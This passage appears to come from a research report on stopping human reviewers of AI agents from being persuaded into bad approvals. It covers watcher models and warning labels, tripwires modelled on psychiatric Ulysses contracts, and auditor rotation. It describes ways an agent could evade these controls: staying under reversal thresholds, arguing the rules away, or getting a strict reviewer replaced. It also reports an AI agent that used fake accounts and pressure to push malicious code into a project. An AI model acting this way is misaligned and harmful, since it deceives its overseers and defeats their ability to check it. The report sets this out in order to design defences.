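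### Why these warnings worked when others failed

General warnings did little against flattering chatbots and biased writing assistants. Warnings from the warden and DISARM were different because they arrived during the conversation, referred to particular sentences and motives, and came from something other than the persuader. No experiment has varied all three features separately, but there is some evidence on each.

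The evidence is strongest for making warnings specific. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points when they saw no notice and 13.1 points when a prominent label said it was an AI, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. They moved only 6.3 points. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, with other AI models in place of users, the manipulative model's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it could only announce a risk.

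Timing may matter less than it seems to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the notice before they started chatting, and it still halved the effect. Smith and colleagues had no group that saw DISARM's information in advance, so their experiment cannot show how much live delivery added.

How much an outside source helps is also uncertain. In the simulations, telling the user's stand-in to be sceptical worked about as well as using some of the wardens, although several wardens did better. An outside watcher can add information the user lacks, such as the adviser's motive or the fact that nobody has answered her last question.

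The "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues put on books were live and specific, but made no significant difference. They left out how the chatbot was promoting the books. When the researchers later explained the manipulation in full, the labelled group's rate of choosing sponsored books fell by 5 percentage points, almost exactly as much as among people who had never seen a label. Salvi and colleagues infer that the explanation gave people information the labels had not. A note that the agent is seeking access would be just as useless to the reviewer, but she could check a note that it has given her three reasons to hurry and no evidence that the access is safe.

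### What the warnings cost

Warnings can also lead people to reject good advice. When the adviser was honest, the warden lowered the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 14.8 points in the simulations.

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often the adviser is manipulative. If it is manipulative in one conversation out of fifty, then going by the results with human participants, a warden would prevent about 7 bad decisions in every 1,000 conversations and spoil about 84 good ones. It would be worth having only if a bad decision did at least 12 times as much damage as losing a good one. That is plausible for a request to delete the company's backups, but much less so for a request to rename a folder. The company could also reduce the damage from spoiled decisions by having the warden suggest a check instead of a refusal, since the users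 who offered an honest agent a few files instead of a whole folder had lost very little.

Smith and colleagues could not measure this drawback, because every participant in their experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot. People who saw the warnings rated its advice as less accurate and less helpful, which was fair in this case, but false warnings about a good adviser might have had the same effect. Their trust in AI assistants in general also fell, as did that of participants without DISARM once they learned what the chatbot had been doing. The belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had seen the warnings.

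A watcher also influences the person it is helping. In the investment task, the warden described an honest adviser's interest in the best expected return as possibly manipulative, which strengthened some users' preference for avoiding losses. If a second model sends the reviewer notes every day, the company also has to measure how those notes change her verdicts.

### Spotting tactics or measuring change

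A watcher could look for manipulative tactics in what the model writes, or for changes in the person it is talking to. The tactics are easier to check for because they appear in the transcript, but they turn out to be weak evidence of whether anyone has changed their mind.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, directly compared signs of manipulation in conversations with changes in people's beliefs. For a dataset called PUPPET, they collected conversations between 1,035 British and American adults and a chatbot about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, some a benevolent one and some none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then scored the transcripts using methods that earlier studies had developed for detecting manipulation, deception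 or unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had practically no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14.

Shen and colleagues next gave four AI models the transcript and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was between 0.38 and 0.46. This is much better than the detectors' results, but the comparison somewhat favors the models. They had each person's first rating, which helps because someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. They also had to predict the direction of the shift, while the main test of the detectors covered only its size.

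Even the best predictions were poor. Their typical (root-mean-square) error was about 20 points. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average shift for every participant would have done almost as well. Telling the models about participants' personality and background did not consistently help.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, gave two versions of a model the same kind of hidden goal but told only one to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the public policy experiments, an AI judge found such cues in 30.3% of that version's replies and 8.8% of the other's. Yet the version told to manipulate was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. It did better on some measures in finance and health, but the researchers did not count cues in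 those experiments.

Some cues may even backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and actions, while disparaging other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These correlations are tentative, because the researchers did not adjust for the number of combinations they tested and had to revise the results after finding an error in their data filtering. But if the correlations are even roughly right, a simple count of cues adds together cues that have opposite effects.

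A watcher who counts appeals to guilt or flattery would also miss another kind of persuasion. The models that out-argued expert debaters did so largely by making a great many claims, and the watcher would find nothing wrong with a long list of facts.

The change in the reviewer's own confidence is therefore the better sign to use as a tripwire. Her log already records her confidence before and after each exchange, so her colleague can calculate the change by subtraction, while the best model in Shen and colleagues' test could only estimate such changes. He can then remove the part that confirmed facts explain.

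This is consistent with the success of the warden and DISARM, which both worked by pointing out tactics and motives. Naming a tactic gives someone a reason to look again at a particular sentence while there is still time. Counting tactics afterwards fails because some people resist ten manipulative messages while others give way to a single reasonable one. The warden's instructions covered both kinds of sign, telling it to step in if it saw pressure or false urgency, and also if the user seemed to be "swayed inappropriately".

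### How a watcher can fail

A second model may share the faults of the first. In the experiment with human participants, the adviser and the warden were both Gemini models from Google. The warden still succeeded, but the researchers had told the adviser to manipulate people and the warden to look for manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test the harder case, in which neither model would recognise the fault as one. For example, if both have learned from similar training data that approval steps are mostly a nuisance, the second will not flag that claim when the first makes it.

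Using a watcher from a different developer might help, even if it is a weaker model. In the simulations, manipulative models succeeded 34.7% of the time without a watcher, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as themselves. A company would lose little protection by choosing a less capable watcher, but it would still have to test whether the two models make different mistakes, which it could do with the planted requests it uses to test the reviewer.

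A colleague can share the reviewer's faults too. If he uses the same agent for his own work, or regularly reads its justifications, he sees the same arguments as the reviewer and may be persuaded at about the same time. If both have begun to call a rule "friction", each will find the other's judgement reassuring. None of these experiments used a human colleague as the watcher, so the case for using one rests on reasoning and on the evidence that people misjudge themselves.

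An agent could also invent a colleague to endorse its work. Levy and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but it tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It submitted the code from one fake account, endorsed it from a second, and sent emails pressing the project's maintainer to accept it. People noticed, and the attempt failed. A second opinion helps only if the reviewer knows who gave it, so she should get hers from a named person through a channel that the agent cannot write to.

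It is also hard to generalize from these experiments to a company's reviewers. The participants were members of the public who exchanged roughly ten messages online with a chatbot, about decisions that did not affect their jobs, and then left. A reviewer might see hundreds of warnings over a year, and Smith and colleagues expect repeated warnings to become somewhat less effective. Levy and colleagues have designed experiments on persuading people who oversee AI, but have not yet run them with human participants. They asked eight researchers to estimate how much a scheming AI's persuasion would raise the chance of various bad decisions. For an engineer accepting vulnerable code, one researcher estimated an increase of less than 5 percentage points, reasoning that AI monitors would catch the flaw anyway, while several estimated more than 30.

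### How each arrangement would work for the reviewer

Someone other than the reviewer should decide whether the warning sign has appeared, because otherwise the company depends on the judgement that is in doubt. The reviewer can still help by recording her confidence, which nobody else can do, and by reporting any pressure she feels, which may not show in the log.

A second model can read every conversation, which no colleague has time to do. Its notes to the reviewer should be short, quote the sentence they are about and suggest a check outside the chat. In early trials of DISARM, people mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the conversation and focused on tags attached to the messages. The agent should not be able to see the notes, or it could learn to word its messages to avoid them. The colleague should get copies, because the reviewer can ignore hers. The company also needs to plant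 some harmless requests and count how often the second model objects to them.

The colleague is slower, but he can phone the storage team and be held to account. He should look at the engineers' records and write down his verdict before he reads the agent's case, and he should not work with the agent himself. Someone from outside the team could occasionally take his place, in case his judgment has shifted along with the reviewer's.

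Suppose the agent asks to switch off a nightly check for damaged files, and the reviewer refuses, putting her confidence that this would be safe at 30. The agent replies that the check is slowing everything down and that the team is waiting for her. The second model sends her a note that this is pressure, not evidence, and suggests asking the storage engineers whether anything else does the same job. They confirm that a newer check covers the same files, and she approves the request with a confidence of 80. On Friday her colleague sees an alert and a shift of 50 points, but he does not count the reversal towards the tripwire because a confirmed fact accounts for it.

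The next week she goes from 30 to 80 on a similar request. This time the agent wrote four calm paragraphs with no flattery or urgency, and the second model flagged nothing. The log contains no fact that anyone confirmed, so her colleague counts this change as a warning sign.

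## Binding the response: Ulysses contracts and advance directives

Suppose the colleague finds a third unexplained reversal in four weeks. Under the rule she signed in January, the reviewer cannot approve requests for the next two weeks. By June she may think the rule is silly and have plausible reasons, some of them supplied by the model, but the rule is useful only if it takes effect anyway.

### From Homer to Elster

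In Homer's story, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. Before they tie him, he blocks their ears with wax so that the men enforcing the arrangement can't hear the song. When he begs, two of them add more rope instead of releasing him. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot and the danger has passed.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up options, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it to convince the enemy that it will not retreat. He later wrote about people who use the same method against their own future wishes. In a 1984 article, he gave the example of a cocaine addiction clinic in Denver, where a patient could write a letter confessing to the addiction, leave it with the clinic and take laboratory tests at random times. In his letter,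 one doctor asked the state medical board to revoke his licence. If a test found cocaine, the clinic would post the letter, and the patient could not stop it by explaining that this particular lapse didn't matter.

The philosopher Jon Elster defined self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), roughly, as making one decision now to increase the chance of carrying out another later. He had treated constitutions as a society binding itself, but by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he had come to think that they often bind other people. The same doubt applies to a tripwire. A reviewer binds herself if she writes the rule and asks her colleague to enforce it. But if the company imposes it on her, it is an ordinary workplace rule, and the company can't defend it by saying that she chose it.

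### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania, a state of high energy in which they may take serious risks and refuse treatment because they feel well. Many think clearly between episodes. An *advance directive* lets them state how they want to be treated if they later lose the capacity to decide. In a *Ulysses contract*, which psychiatrists also call a self-binding directive, the person lists signs that an episode is beginning and authorises doctors to treat them when those signs appear, even if they then refuse. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that the person cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

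The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient's directive listed manic symptoms and stopping medication as triggers for immediate admission and treatment with a named drug. Without a directive, Dutch doctors generally have to wait until a patient's condition threatens serious harm. Another patient said this rule would never have helped, because "I just don't reach that level".

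Few Dutch patients have completed a directive, and doctors rarely use one to provide compulsory care. The interviews describe failures at several points. One directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and its owner found it hard to say when excitement became the start of mania. Another patient's sister phoned to warn that things were going badly, but the staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. A nurse practitioner expected a court to authorise treatment within three days, but it did not, even though everyone, including the court, agreed the case was urgent. One hospital ward did not learn that a patient had a directive until a week after admitting her.

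Van Melle and colleagues propose a faster procedure in which the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts would apply together, and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. Their interviews cannot show the views of people who decided against a directive, but the practical problems they found would also affect a company. If a rule suspends the reviewer only "after a management review", she may keep approving requests for weeks before managers find time to hold it.

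Many patients like the idea of self-binding. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) asked people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK whether an advance care plan should be respected even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who took part, 77% thought this was a good idea and 10% thought it was not. Of the 463 supporters who gave clear reasons, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell". Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or avoiding risk.

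These figures probably overstate support. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. It also didn't mention forced treatment. But many respondents knew what compulsion was like. Of those who explained their answers, 34% had been detained in hospital at least once (36% of supporters and 25% of opponents).

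### Whether self-chosen signs work

*The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder* (2004) describes a method for preparing a patient's list of warning signs over three one-hour sessions. The patient recalls two manic episodes and marks the point in each when they lost *insight*, the ability to recognise that they were ill. The list can include only signs that came before that point in both episodes. The patient then keeps a mood diary for at least a week while well, and crosses off any listed sign that appears in it. This leaves four to six signs, such as becoming boastful or playing a particular piece of lively music. No single sign is specific enough, so the patient watches for several together.

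Two or three of the earliest signs become warning signs. When one appears, the patient checks daily instead of weekly and puts off impulsive decisions. Later signs are danger signs, and when one appears, the patient contacts a named professional. The reviewer could borrow the diary step by going through her January records and discarding any sign that often appeared when nothing was wrong.

Perry, Tarrier and Morriss tested this kind of training in 1999. They randomly assigned 69 patients who had relapsed in the past year to routine care alone or routine care plus 7 to 12 sessions with a research psychologist. A quarter of the untrained patients had a manic relapse within 17 weeks, compared with 65 weeks for a quarter of the trained patients. Trained patients also functioned better, particularly at work, but the training had no effect on depression.

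This is probably because the early signs of mania usually differ from what patients feel between episodes, whereas depression often begins as a worsening of symptoms they already have. Capture may be more like depression. A reviewer who is slowly giving way approves a few more requests and makes slightly fewer calls, without feeling that anything is new. Signs that depend on her noticing a change in herself will probably fail, which is another reason to use the cumulative-sum chart.

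Later trials of the training are encouraging but hard to interpret. Morriss, Faizal and colleagues (2007), in *Interventions for helping people recognise early signs of recurrence in bipolar disorder*, found eleven randomised trials, six of which reported how long patients went without a new episode. Among patients who had not yet relapsed, those with the training were about 43% less likely to relapse at any given time than those without it (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%). The other five trials did not report this result, which could bias the estimate. In most cases, the training also came with other psychological help. In a protocol of the same title, Kenny (2025) plans a new review that includes comparisons with psychological treatment that doesn't teach early signs.

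The evidence on schizophrenia has the same weakness. *Training to recognise the early signs of recurrence in schizophrenia* (2013) covers 34 trials and reports that 23% of trained patients relapsed, compared with 43% of those who received usual care. The review rates this evidence as very low quality, and only one of the trials taught early signs without additional psychological treatment.

Trials of training measure the combined effect of the signs and the help that follows them. To find out how accurate the signs are, researchers have to record them repeatedly and then see who relapses. Eisner, Drake and Barrowclough (2013), in *Assessing early signs of relapse in psychosis*, found eleven studies that did this. At the median, the signs appeared before 61% of relapses and were absent in 81% of cases without a relapse. A newer review by Gleeson, McGuckian and colleagues (2023), *Systematic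 review of early warning signs of relapse and behavioural antecedents*, found figures of 71% and 64%, meaning fewer missed relapses but more false alarms. Both reviews found very large differences between studies, partly because researchers often set the threshold after seeing the data.

Patients' own lists have had little separate testing. In one small study in Eisner and colleagues' review, individual lists caught three of the four relapses (a sensitivity of 75%), but the study had only 20 patients. When no relapse followed, the lists were wrong 56% of the time. Relapse is common in these illnesses, and roughly half of patients have another episode in the year after a manic one. If capture is rare, an alarm about relapse is therefore more likely to be real than an equally accurate alarm about capture.

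Eisner and colleagues also point out a problem with counting false alarms. In some studies, patients received extra medication when warning signs appeared. If the medication prevented a relapse, the sign would be counted as a false alarm even though it had been correct. A company that suspends reviewers early will have the same problem, because it may never see the bad approvals that a justified suspension prevented.

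Frequent checks matter because there may be little time to act. In bipolar disorder, patients usually have two to four weeks between noticing early signs of mania and losing insight, although some have only a few days. *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* describes interviews with 145 patients and 80 relatives. About half of the patients reported at least a week between noticeable symptoms and relapse, and between 7% and 8% reported less than a day. Eisner and colleagues conclude that monthly checks are likely to be too late for many relapses.

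According to *The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder*, patients notice approaching mania about a week before their carers do, partly because some signs are private feelings. That supports keeping the reviewer's own reports among the signs. But these patients were looking for a pattern they had already experienced, and the reviewer may have no earlier capture to learn from.

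Early signs also work better alongside continuous protection than in place of it. In the trials that Eisner and colleagues reviewed, patients who took medication only when signs appeared did worse than those who took an adequate dose all the time, but better than those whose treatment waited for a full relapse. By analogy, a company should not let one reviewer delete backups alone just because it has set warning signs to show when the AI is starting to persuade her.

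### Whether written plans change what happens

An accurate warning sign is of little use if nobody follows the plan. Trials of written crisis plans have mostly measured whether patients were later admitted or treated against their will. These plans recorded patients' preferences but generally left doctors free to depart from them, so they were advance directives but not binding ones like Ulysses contracts.

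Claire Henderson and colleagues (2004) tested *joint crisis plans*, which patients in southern England negotiated with their clinical team. The plans described each patient's signs of relapse, treatment preferences and practical needs. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested the plans again in a much larger English trial. In France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) tested directives that patients wrote with the help of peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves.

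| Trial | Participants | Follow-up | Compulsory admission or treatment with a plan | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 160 | 15 months | 13% | 27% |
| Thornicroft and colleagues | 569 | 18 months | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland and colleagues | 394 | 12 months | 27% | 40% |

The differences in the first and last trials were statistically significant, but the one in Thornicroft and colleagues' trial was not. Thornicroft and colleagues suggested that some sites had not fully carried out the plans. Staff often combined planning with routine review meetings, where patients' preferences had little influence. In the French trial, peer workers gave patients dedicated help with their directives. The contrast fits the idea that a plan needs people who take it seriously, although the trials also differed in their patients and health systems.

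Meta-analyses published before the French trial found a moderate benefit. Mark de Jong and colleagues (2016) estimated that advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 23%. Emma Molyneaux and colleagues (2019) estimated that crisis planning reduced them by 25%, but found no clear effect on voluntary admissions. The plans may have helped people accept care before anyone forced it on them, or the conversations behind the plans may have improved trust between patients and staff. A trial that compares a plan with no plan cannot separate these explanations.

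As of December 2026, no randomised trial appears to have compared binding directives with non-binding ones. Some of the Dutch interviewees thought that a binding directive could make compulsion less necessary, because it reminded patients of what they had wanted when well. Likewise, if the reviewer sees her own January entry when she is about to reverse a refusal, she may stop before anyone has to suspend her.

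### Whether the plan has to bind

Some plans work without enforcement. An *if-then plan* links a situation to an action, such as "If the model tells me the team is waiting, I will call the team". In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. In 2024, Sheeran and colleagues analyzed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated.

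This last finding limits how much if-then plans can do against capture. They help people who still want to do something but might forget, hesitate or get distracted. A plan can help the reviewer remember to make a phone call in a busy week. But if the model has convinced her that the call is a waste of time, she will remember the plan and see no reason to follow it.

*Deposit contracts* add a penalty. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account in which they could deposit their own money for six months. They would then take a urine test for nicotine, and lose the money to charity if they failed. Only 11% accepted, but the whole group offered the account was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The effect lasted until a surprise test at 12 months.

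Deposits can be more effective than rewards, but their main drawback is that many people refuse them. In an American trial by Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015), some smokers were offered $800 for quitting. Others had to put down $150 of their own, which they would get back along with $650 if they quit. About 90% accepted the pure reward but only 14% accepted the deposit, so the reward helped more people overall, with 15.7% staying off cigarettes for six months compared with 10.2% of those offered deposits. Among people who would have accepted either scheme, however, Halpern and colleagues estimated that the deposit raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points more than the reward did.

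If reviewers are like these smokers, few will volunteer for a penalty, and those who do will tend to be the ones already worried about their judgement. A company that wants to protect every important approval therefore has to make the tripwire a condition of the job. A required tripwire loses some of the moral force of self-binding, but the company can still let each reviewer help choose her warning signs, and it can explain the consequences before she accepts the role.

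Traders are a closer comparison, because their situation changes what they want to do. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Rawley Heimer and colleagues (2025) compared people's plans with their later decisions in brokerage records and experiments. People typically planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they often took their gains early and kept going after losses. More people were willing to take the risk at all when they could commit to their original plan.

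Urs Fischbacher, Gerson Hoffmann and Simeon Schudy (2017) found in an experimental market that access to automatic selling orders made participants more likely to sell assets at a loss. A reviewer's reversal limit could fail as an unenforced loss limit does. She can easily write "Three reversals and I stop" in January, but when the third reversal comes in June, it will look like an exception. Nobody argued with the traders in either study, and a persuasive model would presumably make stopping harder. The company's software should therefore remove her approval button when the colleague records the third reversal, so that nobody has to persuade her to stop.

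### Why the earlier self should win

Enforcing an advance directive raises a moral question, because the person who later objects to it may be right. One opponent in Gergel and colleagues' survey wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another argued that people may reasonably change their minds when they face a real situation rather than the hypothetical one they planned for.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are so central to him that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased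 to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel still bound by her promise. She made it to the young man, and she may see her middle-aged husband as a different self who cannot release her from it. The case explains why she might owe the young man loyalty, but it does not show that he was right about the land. The older man might have learned something about farming or become greedy, and the promise requires her to refuse in either case.

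The nobleman also resembles the reviewer more than a patient with mania does, because he is not ill and can reason, explain himself and run an estate. Most supporters of self-binding in the survey justified overruling themselves by the distorted thinking that comes with illness, so they would have no grounds for overruling him.

Ronald Dworkin defended the earlier self in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mystery novels by jumping between pages, painted the same picture repeatedly, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagines that, years before, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, should doctors let her die?

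Dworkin says they should follow the directive. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a painting, from *critical interests*, which are a person's convictions about what makes their life good as a whole. Margo still has experiences, but she can no longer form or revise a view of her life as a whole. So on his account, her earlier decision remains her most recent exercise of autonomy, and overriding it would disrespect the person she has been.

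Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who had criticised psychiatric Ulysses contracts in the 1980s, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She objected that people who write directives often know little about what dementia will be like and may wrongly expect it to be miserable. She also argued that many people care less than Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape. Because the present patient is the one who will live or die, Dresser thought that her interest in a life she enjoys should count against a document she can no longer understand.

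Neither side gives the January reviewer authority over the June reviewer's judgement of a request. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the capacity to make such decisions, which a captured reviewer still has. He would let a competent person revise an earlier decision. Dresser's point about ignorance applies even more strongly here, because the reviewer knows more about the databases in June than she did in January. Some of her new leniency may be an improvement, as the earlier discussion of justified changes of mind showed.

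The tripwire can avoid this problem by binding only the procedure. In January, the reviewer decides only that, if certain signs appear, a second reviewer will decide in June whether anyone may delete the backups, without hearing the model's case. If the first reviewer's new view is sound, the second can reach it from the same facts. The nobleman's wife, by contrast, could only revoke the document or leave it in force.

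A patient who refuses an injection is defending their own body, and a doctor needs very strong grounds to overrule them. The reviewer, by contrast, approves requests on her employer's behalf, and the employer may reassign that task for ordinary reasons such as illness or a conflict of interest. It still owes her fair treatment, because a suspension can embarrass her and damage her career, but it doesn't have to prove she has lost her reason before asking someone else to decide for two weeks.

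### A ladder of responses

Stronger evidence should lead to a stronger response. In the bipolar action plan, warning signs lead to closer monitoring, and danger signs to professional help. A similar plan for the reviewer could have four levels of response. The numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Trigger | What happens | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | One unexplained reversal, or her own report that she feels pushed | The approval waits until the next working day while she checks the model's claims outside the chat | Ends automatically |
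| Second opinion | A second unexplained reversal within four weeks | Someone who has not seen the model's case decides the request | The second reviewer, by deciding |
| Loss of approval power | A third within four weeks, or failure on two successive sets of test items | Others handle her requests for two weeks and decide her three suspect approvals afresh | The manager, after two weeks and a passed test |
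| Review of past decisions | She fails that test, or the second reviewer refuses at least two of the three suspect approvals | Someone outside the team re-examines her approvals since her last passed test, starting with those the company can still undo | The outside examiner, by reporting to the manager |

For actions that nobody can undo, the company should skip the pause and go straight to a second opinion. If the overseer reports feeling pushed, she loses only a day on one request. She would soon stop reporting it if each report suspended her approval power for two weeks.

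The last step is easy to forget because a suspension protects only future decisions. The reviewer may have been giving in to the agent for months before the signs appeared, and her approvals from that period are still in force, including any permanent access she granted it. Her colleague can use her test results to decide how far back to look. If she passed in March and failed in June, the colleague should start with the approvals from April.

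A suspended reviewer should not be able to end her own suspension. A captured reviewer and a wrongly suspected one would both say their judgement was fine, and both would probably mean it, so the manager couldn't tell them apart by what they said. If she could cancel the rule whenever she disagreed with it, she could cancel it when she was captured, which is when she needs it. She might also repeat arguments that came from the model, and for the same reason the model should have no channel to the person who decides.

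The colleague shouldn't decide alone either, since he works beside her every day and may find it hard to refuse her. The manager who set the threshold is a better choice, and can judge new evidence without judging her state of mind. If she says the colleague missed a log entry in which the storage engineer confirmed a fact, the manager can check the log and cancel the alarm. The suspension stands if she says only that she has thought carefully and feels certain.

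She needs a quick hearing. Following the Dutch proposal, the manager could promise to hear her and answer within one working day, while the suspension stays in force. Each step should also have a fixed end or a test she can pass, so that a false alarm does not lead to her permanent removal.

The plan also needs to name the people it depends on. *The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder* recommends listing three professionals or services to contact, one of which is always available, and having the people responsible sign the plan. Other staff sometimes ignore plans that the clinical team has not endorsed. The company should name at least two substitute reviewers and make sure they have time for the work. Otherwise, the first urgent request during a suspension will give everyone a reason to make an exception and let the suspended reviewer approve it.

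Finally, the rule must be open to change. The same guide recommends reviewing a plan every year and after each relapse, and one Dutch patient said that every episode had helped her make her directive more specific. The reviewer and her manager could meet after every alarm, including the false ones. The reviewer may propose a change at any time, but it should take effect only after, say, 30 days, and only if someone who doesn't use the model agrees. The delay gives people time to notice that the proposal came shortly after the model generated complaints about the rule.

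### Where the analogy with psychiatry fails

Bipolar disorder is a diagnosable illness, and most people who write a self-binding directive have already had the episodes they want to guard against. They can compare past relapses to find which signs came first. The reviewer has never knowingly been captured, so she has to guess which signs will come first. The signs used in the medical trials were only moderately accurate even with past episodes to draw on, so her first list will probably be less accurate.

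Patients also recover, and can then say whether they are glad that someone overruled them. A reviewer captured by a model may not recover. She might come back after two weeks still holding the view that the model gave her, and resent the suspension. To check for a change, the company could ask her to judge the three suspect requests again from the facts alone, before she sees the second reviewer's verdicts. If she now refuses them, that suggests the model's arguments had swayed her. If she still approves them, she may be right, or the influence may have lasted.

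The most serious difference is that an AI system with an aim of its own might plan around the rule if it knew it, which an illness can't do. It could stay below the threshold by pressing the reviewer on only two important requests in any four weeks, or spend May persuading her that the tripwire was out of date. It could even use the rule to get rid of a reviewer it found difficult. By giving her sound reasons that are hard to confirm, it could make her justified reversals look unexplained, and the company would replace her with someone who might be easier to persuade.

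Most company agents probably have no such plan, but a few precautions take little effort. The company should keep the ladder and the names of the substitutes out of the agent's reach, as it does with the data behind the signs. The colleague should count reversals over six months as well as four weeks, which would expose a steady rate of two a month. The substitutes need the same tripwires as the reviewer they replace, and the company should choose between them at random so that the agent can't predict which one it will face next.

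## Rotating reviewers: evidence from auditing and inspection

The safeguards so far mostly depend on someone noticing a sign. *Rotation* replaces a reviewer after a fixed time, whether or not anything seems wrong. A reviewer who starts a six-month term in January hands over at the end of June, even if her colleague has found nothing in her log. This is useful against slow capture, which can change her first verdicts and so leave no reversals to count. Nobody has to accuse her of anything, and the agent can't avoid the handover by arguing more gently.

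Rotation on a fixed date doesn't take account of the reviewer's judgement. It removes a good reviewer as readily as one the model has won over, and a reviewer who is won over in February keeps her powers until June. A company therefore still needs tripwires based on warning signs. Accounting firms seem to use both methods. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, studied 3,973 changes of the partner in charge of an American company's audit. Changes that came before the legal deadline, and that were not explained by an ordinary event such as retirement, were associated with serious problems, such as a company having to correct its published accounts. The firms were apparently reacting to warning signs, but often ones that appeared only after the damage was done.

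As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested rotation for people who oversee AI. Most of the evidence on rotation comes from auditing, where the worry is that an auditor who has worked with the same client for years will stop questioning it.

### The rules for auditors

American accounting firms have rotated lead audit partners since the 1970s, at first after seven years. The energy company Enron then collapsed in a fraud that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut the limit to five years. In 2014 a European Union law went further and required listed companies, banks and insurers to rotate their whole audit firm. The limits below come from that law, FM Magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014), and American guidance reproduced by PwC (2003).

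| Who must rotate | Longest term | Time away before returning |
|---|---|---|
| US lead partner, and the partner who reviews the lead's work | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other US audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firms | 10 years, or up to 20 if the company invites competing bids and 24 if several firms share the audit | 4 years |
| US audit firms | No limit | |

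The United States also considered limiting how long a firm could audit the same company. Its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, asked for comments on the idea in 2011. Companies overwhelmingly opposed it, the House of Representatives passed a bill against it in 2013, and the regulator dropped it. Six US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody appears to have announced a limit on how long those auditors may serve.

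### Replacing the lead partner

The main argument for rotation is that a new auditor takes a fresh look. She did not approve last year's methods and has no friendship with the client's managers to protect. But she may need a year to learn why the company records its sales as it does, and until then she is easier to mislead.

In China, the fresh look seems to have mattered more. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used data on audit adjustments, which are corrections that an auditor has a company make before it publishes its accounts. They are a fairly direct measure of quality, because each one is something the auditor caught. Adjustments were more frequent in a new partner's first year after a mandatory change. They were also more frequent in the departing partner's final year, probably because partners take more care when they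 know a successor will soon read their files.

The benefit may depend on how well other safeguards work. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 Chinese listed companies and found better audits in the three years after a change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Rotation made no difference where the law was more developed or a few large firms dominated.

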